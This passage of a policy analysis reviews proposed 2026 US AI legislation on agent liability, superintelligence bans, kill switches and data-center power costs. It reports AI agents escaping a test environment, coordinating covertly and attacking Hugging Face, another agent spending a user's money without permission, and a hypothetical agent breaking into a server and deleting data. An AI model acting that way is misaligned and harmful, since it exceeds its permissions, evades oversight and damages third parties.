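Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1, 2026, that Hawley and Murphy had introduced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to impose criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it failed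 to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

Hawley had argued for the idea at a hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. But a March 2026 draft by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also seeking a duty of care for AI companies in September. A duty of care is close to a negligence rule, so it may be easier to pass than Trahan's proposal.

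### A worked example

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent guesses a password, enters one supplier's server and deletes its order records, which costs the supplier $2 million. Nobody told the agent to break in. The retailer used the agent as advertised, without modifying it. The developer knew the agent could hack, and it had installed safeguards that a court would consider reasonable.

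Under present law, the supplier would struggle to recover its losses and could easily have to bear all of them. The main hacking law requires proof of intent, and neither company intended a break-in. A negligence claim against the developer fails because its safeguards were reasonable, and one against the retailer would be hard to win because it had no obvious reason to expect trouble. A product liability claim depends on whether the state's courts treat the agent as a product and on whether the supplier can prove a defect. Some courts might also refuse to award damages for lost data and sales without physical damage.

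| Rule | Developer | Retailer | Likely result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Probably not liable unless a court finds a product defect | Probably not liable | May recover nothing |
| CLAIM Act, October 2026 draft | Liable despite reasonable care, if the final text covers this kind of loss | Not the draft's main target | Good chance of recovering $2 million |
| AI LEAD Act, as introduced | Liable if the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous | Dismissed if the developer can be sued and can pay | Depends on proving or inferring a defect, and on who may sue |
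| AI Agent Accountability Act | Not liable, because its safeguards were reasonable | Not liable, because it did not know | Probably recovers nothing |

Because of a drafting problem, the AI LEAD Act may not let companies sue. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue names only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court might therefore dismiss a suit by the supplier, which would then have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

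Read literally, the AI LEAD Act might also not cover accidents with unreleased models, which are among the accidents that most worry supporters of mandatory testing. Its rules on defective products concern the product "at the time of sale or distribution". In July 2026, OpenAI was still testing the models whose agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There was no separate deployer to share the blame. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

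### Is existing law enough?

Some on the left, like the White House, object that Congress doesn't need new law. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why lawmakers would panic when they "could just use existing laws". They consider mass panic a terrible setting for making policy, and they suspect that money worries at OpenAI and Anthropic are behind the talk of slowing down.

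The argument that existing law is enough has some merit for ordinary harms. Fraud remains illegal when a company commits it with AI, and *Garcia* got past the first stage without a new statute. Courts also need time to interpret new laws, so a rushed one could add uncertainty. A statement to senators that LawAI published agrees that existing law will work well in some respects, but warns that courts may respond slowly and leave some victims uncompensated.

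The objection is much weaker for autonomous agents. Gabriel Weil, the University of Houston law professor who wrote the dynamite example, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. At the September 30 hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point about hacking without human intent. Weil has proposed three legal changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026). Judges might stretch old rules to fit these cases, but companies and victims could wait years to find out.

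The administration also appears to support narrower liability than Bessent's remark suggests. According to The Fulcrum, the White House's March blueprint would not make developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and it advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability. It's hard to rely on lawsuits for safety while limiting them in this way.

### Would liability keep useful products off the market?

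Liability can lead companies to make a product safer, but it also risks leading them not to sell it. In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive several manufacturers out of the US market for childhood vaccines, and Congress created a separate compensation program in 1986 to keep supplies going. Liability could similarly keep a valuable AI tool off the market, such as one that helps doctors catch rare diseases but sometimes makes expensive mistakes.

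Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers most. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would remove emerging accountability without replacing it. In a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act's sponsors say their bill leaves companies free to innovate and only makes them answer for their choices.

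A company may reasonably fear a large damages award over a choice that looked sensible at the time. A clear federal rule would reduce this uncertainty, but strict liability would still raise costs. The worry about small firms is strongest for the AI LEAD Act, which defines AI very broadly. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability avoids much of this problem by covering only frontier developers, and only when their models cause catastrophic harm.

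### Paying after a catastrophe

Damages cannot undo deaths, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, even though everyone else would benefit by far more than that.

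In a commentary for LawAI, Weil concedes that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms, but he thinks lawmakers and courts could adapt it. In earlier academic work, he proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages (awards beyond the victim's loss). A developer whose model caused a smaller accident would pay extra if the same failure could have caused a disaster. In the example above, if a smaller, related accident had a 50 percent chance of happening first, the award would have to be $18 billion to make up the missing $9 billion of expected cost.

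An award that large would face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's actual loss will rarely be acceptable. No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss either. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for testing and emergency powers for the worst risks. It is much better suited to the smaller accidents that are already happening. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites the example of OpenAI's Operator agent, which reportedly spent a user's money without permission.

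### Immunity for companies that meet a standard

Some lawmakers would offer a safe harbor, meaning immunity from certain lawsuits in return for meeting set standards. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced one such bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers when their AI makes an error while professionals such as doctors and lawyers are using it to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and how it is meant to behave. The bill would still allow state-law claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

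This makes some sense for professionals, who can check an AI system's advice and already answer to their own clients. It wouldn't affect the retailer's agent. A broader safe harbor could protect any frontier developer that passed an outside assessment, which might persuade companies to accept mandatory testing. But a company with full immunity would have little financial reason to fix a problem the assessors missed.

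The AI LEAD Act would give companies less protection. A product that broke an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the company's favor. Congress could also presume that a company that met the standard had taken reasonable care, but let the victim prove otherwise. This middle course would reward compliance without excusing a company that knew about a danger and ignored it.

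## The case for banning superintelligence and self-improving AI

Mandatory testing and liability would both let companies keep building more capable models. Sanders and Casar want Congress to stop some of that work, mainly on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same.

RSI worries people because each model could speed up the development of the next. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model cuts the time needed for its successor by a third. The next four models would take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or about 29 months in total instead of 48, and safety researchers would have less time to study each one. But improvements may also get harder to find. If each step took 50 percent more work than the one before, every model would still take 12 months. People who agree that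 superintelligence is dangerous can therefore disagree about how soon RSI would produce it.

Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" that would restrain RSI "until we have better control on the situation", and he thought some Republicans might support it. He did not present a draft, and when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to a much broader bill that he and Sanders had introduced in September.

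### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. A system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

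The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including for use inside a company. One of these is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which is how the bill covers self-improving AI. Others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

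Separately, developers would have to pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would cover new models far less capable than today's best. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Developers would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit their plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it.

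The pause has no fixed end date. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by failing to staff the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies would avoid the outside assessment if officials did not act.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolving the company.

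Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by December 2. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a floor speech that day, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He is also in line to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he could hold hearings on AI, but he will not control the bill if it goes to the Commerce Committee again.

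### Slotkin's pause and the kill-switch bills

In an interview published on December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said for the first time that developers should immediately pause work on the most advanced models, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). She also wants to halt data-center construction and sales of powerful chips to China.

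Slotkin also proposes a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which, unlike most joint committees, could send bills to the floor. A similar committee could keep AI bills from having to pass through several committees with competing claims to them, but creating it would not pause AI development.

Kill-switch bills would let developers keep building powerful systems, provided someone could turn them off. Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill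 switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend.

A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. It should work well on a model that runs only in its developer's own data centers, but poorly on one that has copied itself elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limitation. Supporters of a ban want to stop companies from building a system that could escape this way.

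| Proposal | Sponsor | Latest status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Introduced September 23, 2026; no committee action by December 2 | Permanent ban on superintelligence and precursor traits; pause on advanced AI |
| "Skinny bill" on RSI | Casar | Call for a bill, November 11, 2026 | Ban on uncontrolled RSI |
| Temporary ban on recursive AI | Ro Khanna (D-California) | Planned as part of a wider bill, September 29, 2026 | Temporary ban on RSI |
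| Pause on the most advanced models | Slotkin | Call in an interview, December 7, 2026 | Immediate pause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Developers must be able to shut systems down |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Senate blocked fast-tracking in September 2026 | Kill switch |

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports Khanna's plan. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports the failed attempt to advance Kennedy's bill.

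### Why supporters want a ban

Sanders's main argument is that people could lose control of superintelligent or self-improving AI. The prepared remarks for his December 2 speech cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, on the risk of human extinction (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). They also cited warnings about losing control from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk and more than 1,000 scientists. Sanders told reporters in September that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

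These warnings are good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how likely it is. Supporters answer that the burden of proof should be on the developers. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligent system would be safe, partly because current tests cannot reliably establish how a model will behave once it is more capable than its testers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

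Supporters want a law rather than voluntary restraint because a company that stops alone may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals, one of which may build superintelligence anyway. Each company could therefore keep going even if all of them would rather stop together. A ban would bind all US developers at once, which would solve this problem among them but not between them and foreign companies.

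Sanders conceded in his speech that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two-thirds of Americans polled saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

The risk of extinction is a stronger argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. People could die if a pause delayed new medicines, but researchers could still develop those medicines later, whereas extinction is irreversible. Unless Congress repealed it, a permanent ban would block the benefits of these systems even after someone had learned to build them safely. Casar's idea of a ban that lasts until there is better control avoids this objection, but Congress would have to define "better control."

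### Does AI already speed up its own development?

The case for acting in 2027 is stronger if recursive self-improvement has already begun. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This is direct evidence of a feedback effect. But AI tends to do best on well-specified tasks, so research as a whole may have sped up by less.

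METR published broader results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The length of task that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that continued, the figure would pass 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in late August 2027, during the 120th Congress's first year. Models that can do a month's work could take over a lot of AI research. The trend alone doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, because companies have also been using more computing power.

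Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

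One way to reconcile the two is that AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster. Suppose a project takes 50 days of coding and 50 days of experiments. If AI cuts the coding time by 90 percent, the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took only 10 of the original 100 days, the project would still take 91 days.

Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely, to mean any use of AI in building models. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements, though the company made them itself. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, and it clearly does a lot of the work at Google. But there is not yet good evidence that any company's models can keep improving their successors without people directing the research.

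### What could a law measure?

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would need about 290,000 days to carry out 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 such chips would need 29 days. An effort of that size is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and leaves purchase records.

But computing power is a poor guide to danger. As with the FRONTIER Act's threshold, a dangerous model could fall below the limit as methods improved, and recursive self-improvement would improve those methods. A ban based on 10^25 operations would miss the many small experiments behind such a model. It could also catch a large scientific model that cannot plan or deceive.

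A limit on the share of research done by AI would address RSI more directly, but there is no agreed way to measure that share. Google would exceed a 50 percent limit if regulators counted the code that AI writes, but not if they counted only changes made without human help, which were about 12 percent of the total. A company could evade the limit by having an engineer approve every change without reading it. The limit would also restrict useful work, such as using AI to find security flaws or study how models behave.

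Capability tests come closest to what supporters fear. But whether a system passes a test of "most domains or tasks" depends on which tasks the tester chooses and which people the system has to beat. METR found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization tasks, but those tasks are only a small part of what people do. The definition in a 2025 bill from Hawley also refers to long-term autonomous operation, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. This might exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions, even though someone could later turn it into an agent.

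A developer also has to train a system, at least partly, before testing what it can do, and by then the developer may already possess an illegal system. That gives companies a reason not to test. The penalty for recklessness should discourage this, but prosecutors would need to prove that the company knew about the risk and ignored it.

A more immediate problem is that the list of precursor traits seems to cover existing models. Reason, a libertarian magazine generally hostile to regulation, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier developers already have. The sponsors' own words support this reading. When they announced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and simpler ones would presumably remain legal. Still, voters who support a ban on some future superintelligence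 may not expect it to take away the chatbot they use now.

A skinny bill could avoid part of this problem by regulating conduct. For example, Congress could forbid a company from letting an AI system train its successor unless a person approves each stage. That conduct is easier to define than a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. But the rule would do less to slow recursive self-improvement, because a person can approve a stage in minutes.

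### Enforcing a ban inside companies and in China

Sanders and Casar would have the new department monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, inspectors looking for forbidden research would need to know what a company's chips were doing as well as how many it owned. They would need records of computing jobs, access to code and interviews with staff. Even then, someone could copy a finished model's files before the government destroyed the original.

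Employees may be the best source of evidence about secret projects. Cappelletti says several employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself. He thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. People who believe that have a strong reason to report a secret project, provided the law protects them.

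Enforcement in China would be much harder. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors also want to use export controls. These can limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies get, but they don't show how those companies use the chips they have. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

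Nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and AI inspectors could similarly count chips and find large data centers by their power use. The two governments could therefore probably verify a limit on very large training runs. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to verify because inspectors would have to examine the research itself, which both countries treat as a commercial and military secret.

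The politics of a ban are no easier. Sanders has urged Trump to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on one. But Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress cannot make an unwilling president reach an agreement, though it can tell the executive branch to seek one.

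### Regulated development instead of a ban

Some people who share these fears would rather regulate development than ban it. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wants "a more measured approach". Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, told Newsweek that doing nothing and banning AI are not the only options. He is starting a House caucus on AI safety with Beyer and Moran. Moran's part in both the caucus and the AI Kill Switch Act suggests that some Republicans would accept rules on controllability, which is much less than Casar wants.

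Amodei says he is open to a verifiable pause if it is "truly global" and includes China, which he thinks unlikely. Otherwise, he wants democracies to slow the most advanced work through strong regulation. To keep China far enough behind for democracies to do this, he would control chip exports, tighten security at AI laboratories and crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Amodei has a commercial interest in this plan because Anthropic would stay in business under it, but his point about China still stands. A US pause would protect people from a Chinese superintelligence only if China stopped too. Supporters of a ban can reply that US companies are in the lead, so stopping them would still delay superintelligence.

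Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, doubts the government has a clear legal mechanism for mandating an industry-wide pause. She expects restraints aimed at particular harms, along with product liability and tighter export controls. Congress could create a mechanism by passing a law, so her doubt is mostly about what the government can do now.

Regulated development depends on detecting a dangerous system before it escapes control, so its supporters face much the same measurement problem as supporters of a ban. If capability tests cannot be used to identify a superintelligent system, they cannot reliably show that a system is safe to release.

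## The case for making data centers pay for their own power

The data-center bills are about the electricity AI systems use, while the bills on testing, liability and superintelligence are about what those systems might do. A data center that draws 50 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 40,000 average American homes, and someone has to pay for the power plants and lines that supply it.

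Schumer, Landsman and their allies want data center owners to pay for their own power. They argue that whoever causes a cost should pay it, and that households need protection because they can't choose who runs their power lines. Some Republicans agree. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that makes some data centers pay for the transmission lines they need, so the Democrats' bills in January will add to an existing federal rule.

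### How a data center's demand reaches a household bill

A household's bill covers both electricity and the wires that carry it, and a data center can raise the cost of either.

A large data center may need a new substation, a high-voltage line or stronger equipment many miles from its site. The utility builds these and charges its customers for the cost, plus a return for its investors, over several decades. Regulators decide how much each class of customer pays. If they treat a new line as a benefit to the whole system, households pay part of its cost. Where utilities own their power plants, households can end up paying for new plants in the same way.

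In much of the country, utilities buy power in regional wholesale markets. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour usually sets the price paid to every plant, so extra demand can raise the price of every unit sold. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants for being available when demand is highest.

Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, or $10 million a day. (These figures are illustrative.) New data centers add 2,000 megawatts of demand, and the price rises to $130. The data centers pay $260,000 a day for their own capacity. Everyone else now pays $13 million a day for the same 100,000 megawatts, or about $1.1 billion more a year.

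Charging data centers for their power lines would not prevent this increase. To keep the price down, the region would need more supply, or data centers that cut their power use at peak times.

### What Congress, FERC and the states control

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission, while state commissions set retail rates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tashia Roberson-Wing, a Landsman Aide, Speaks for Making Data Center Grid Upgrades* (2026). Both can regulate charges for the same power line. FERC approves what the line's owner may charge a local utility, and the state commission then decides how the utility divides that charge among households, businesses and data centers.

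Congress can move this boundary by amending the Federal Power Act or by telling FERC to write new rules. It has less control over state commissions. Supreme Court rulings on federalism generally bar Congress from ordering a state agency to carry out a federal policy, but Congress can require the agency to consider one.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September by 417 votes to 3, takes this weaker approach. Its full-cost standard would apply to data centers of 100 megawatts or more, but only in states that chose to adopt it.

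In June 2026, FERC used its existing powers to order regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). But consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, didn't address who would pay for network upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

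PJM also wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). This is a good argument for legislation, because without it, a grid operator's proposal that would protect households can be rejected over jurisdiction.

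In November the grid operator PJM proposed studying connection requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators' filings covered flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### The law Trump signed in December

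The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It is mainly about permits. According to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026), it sets one- and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews of energy and infrastructure projects and assigns eligible "computational-load" customers the transmission costs that utilities incur for them.

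The law divided Democrats. Schumer and 14 other Democratic senators voted for it on November 19, when the Senate passed it 62 to 33. House Democratic leaders opposed it, saying it "guts" the main federal law on environmental review and eliminates judicial review. On December 1, 46 House Democrats voted for it and 165 voted against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

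Opponents feared that faster permits would accelerate the data-center boom (Lavelle, *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, 2026). Activists planned a November 6 protest outside Schumer's home against what they called a "dirty data center deal" (Common Dreams, *'No Blank Checks for Big Tech'*, 2026). Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, but Republicans blocked Merkley's effort to get votes on a series of amendments (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

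The law weakens the case for another bill that covers only transmission. It does less to address capacity prices. Faster permits could eventually lower those prices by bringing new plants into service, but they could also bring new data centers, which usually take less time to build than large power plants.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a substation and lines for one data center. The utility serves 2 million households, which pay half of its shared grid costs, and businesses pay the rest. These figures are illustrative, and the table leaves out financing costs and the investors' return.

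| Who pays | Households' total | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost | $250 million | $125 |
| The data center pays in advance | $0 | $0 |
| The data center pays $25 million a year for 20 years but closes after five, and all customers share what is left | $187.5 million | $93.75 |

If the utility shared the cost among its customers instead of charging the data center in advance, each household would pay $125 more, spread over time. If the utility recovered $50 million in the first year, including its return, each household would pay $12.50 that year, or about a dollar a month. Ten such projects would add more than $10 a month.

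Many proposals include advance payment or a financial guarantee because of the case in the last row of the table. AI companies' plans change quickly, but a power line lasts for decades. A company's promise to pay over 20 years protects households only if the company is still there or has left enough money to cover what it owes.

But charging the data center for everything can also be unfair. If other customers get a fifth of the benefit from the new lines, perhaps through fewer blackouts, a data center that pays the full $500 million is subsidizing them by $100 million. Regulators have to estimate these benefits, and the estimates are easy to dispute.

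### What Democrats want to add

Schumer gave the clearest sign of what his promise on energy costs might mean in late September, when he called the Ratepayer Protection Act "a fraud" and suggested that Democrats wanted more forceful bills from Van Hollen and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico (Davidson (2026), in *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation*). Senate Democrats then blocked the act, which some of them saw as a way to help Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who championed it, win reelection. Husted has since lost, but the objection that the bill is too weak remains.

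Any of the pending bills below will need a new introduction in January.

| Measure | Latest status | Who it covers | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | Introduced in 2026 | Customers of 150 megawatts or more | Payment in advance for grid upgrades |
| No Harm Data Centers Act (Landsman) | Pending on December 3, 2026 | Data centers above 50 megawatts | Separate rates that FERC approves |
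| Make Data Centers Pay Act (Eugene Vindman, D-Virginia) | Introduced by December 3, 2026 | Medium and large data centers | Payment of the full added cost of serving them |
| GRID Act (bipartisan) | Proposed by November 12, 2026 | New data centers of 20 megawatts or more | No connection to the grid |
| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act (Debbie Dingell, D-Michigan) | Introduced in the week of November 30, 2026 | New data centers, and existing ones from 2028 | Federal permits and disclosure |
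| Data Center Oversight Act (Vindman) | Introduced in October 2026 | Data-center operators | Disclosure |
| Construction halt (Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, D-New York) | Introduced by November 12, 2026 | New AI data centers | Stops construction |
| "Mega" bill (Landsman) | Planned; described on December 1, 2026 | Not announced | Combines rules on costs, water, secrecy and land |

**Payment in advance.** Heinrich is the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy Committee, so his bill is a likely starting point in that chamber. According to the committee's section-by-section summary, the bill would require FERC to write rules under which large customers either pay up front for network upgrades or build the upgrades themselves. These customers would also have to provide financial security in case their project failed, which addresses the case of the closed data center in the example above.

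Even if a company pays in advance, households can still end up with the cost if the company later gets its money back as credits on its electricity bills. Another Senate bill, S. 4559, would rule out such credits, according to an automated summary by PRIA, a bill-analysis service.

FERC might not need a new law for some of this. In June the utility FirstEnergy asked it to make data centers pay for connecting to the transmission system, using a method from the gas pipeline industry (Howland (2026), in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection*). But a statute would be harder for a later commission to undo.

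When data centers share a rate class with other businesses, all customers in the class pay rates based on its average costs. A separate class makes it easier to charge data centers for the costs they cause. Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would do this nationally by taking authority over retail sales to the largest data centers away from state regulators.

The bill's text gives FERC "sole authority to approve rates and charges" for these sales (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*), but Landsman describes it more modestly. "It's not that Washington would set the rates," he said on December 1, and he suggested that FERC would only enforce a national standard. He also put the maximum fine at $15 million a day, while the bill sets it at $10 million. He will have to decide which version he wants before adding it to the larger bill.

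The rate rules would not apply to electric cooperatives or to city- and state-owned utilities, so a developer could avoid them by building where a cooperative supplies the power. State regulators have reasons to object. Tony Clark, who runs their national association, told Congress in May that states "oversee the one aspect of rates that customers care about most". They also know their local systems better than FERC does. But a state that badly wants a data center may offer it a cheap rate at other customers' expense. A federal minimum that state commissions applied could limit this without putting FERC in charge of retail rates, though Congress would need to give unwilling states an incentive to take part.

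The GRID Act would keep large new data centers off the grid, so their owners would have to supply their own power. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) lists it among the stronger proposals Democrats might revive. It comes closest to addressing the capacity prices described earlier, because a data center that never joins the regional market can't push up demand there.

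Requiring data centers to run off-grid could also raise household costs indirectly, because many would probably burn gas and compete with utilities for turbines and fuel. They couldn't supply spare power to the grid during a heat wave. Requiring them to pay for new grid-connected plants instead would avoid some of these problems, provided the plants were ready when the data centers opened.

**Disclosure and permits.** Regulators can't allocate costs well if they don't know how much power a project will use. Dingell's bill would create an Energy Department office to issue permits for building and running data centers. Applicants would have to disclose their expected energy and water use, and a permit would depend partly on whether they covered their project's costs, including power generation, transmission and distribution (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from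 higher electricity, water bills*). The office would have 30 days to publish an application and let local people comment.

This combines disclosure with a penalty, since a company that refused to pay could lose its permit. But starting in 2028, the office would have to review existing data centers as well as new ones, and Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200.

Landsman's "mega" bill would also require disclosure of water use and ban secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. He already has a bill on those agreements with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat. The package would also return land to its former use or owners after a data center closes, though Landsman hasn't explained how. Combining these ideas may attract members who care about only one of them. It also gives opponents more to object to, and the secrecy ban might pass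 more easily on its own.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of new AI data centers. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has also supported a moratorium. He is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most energy bills.

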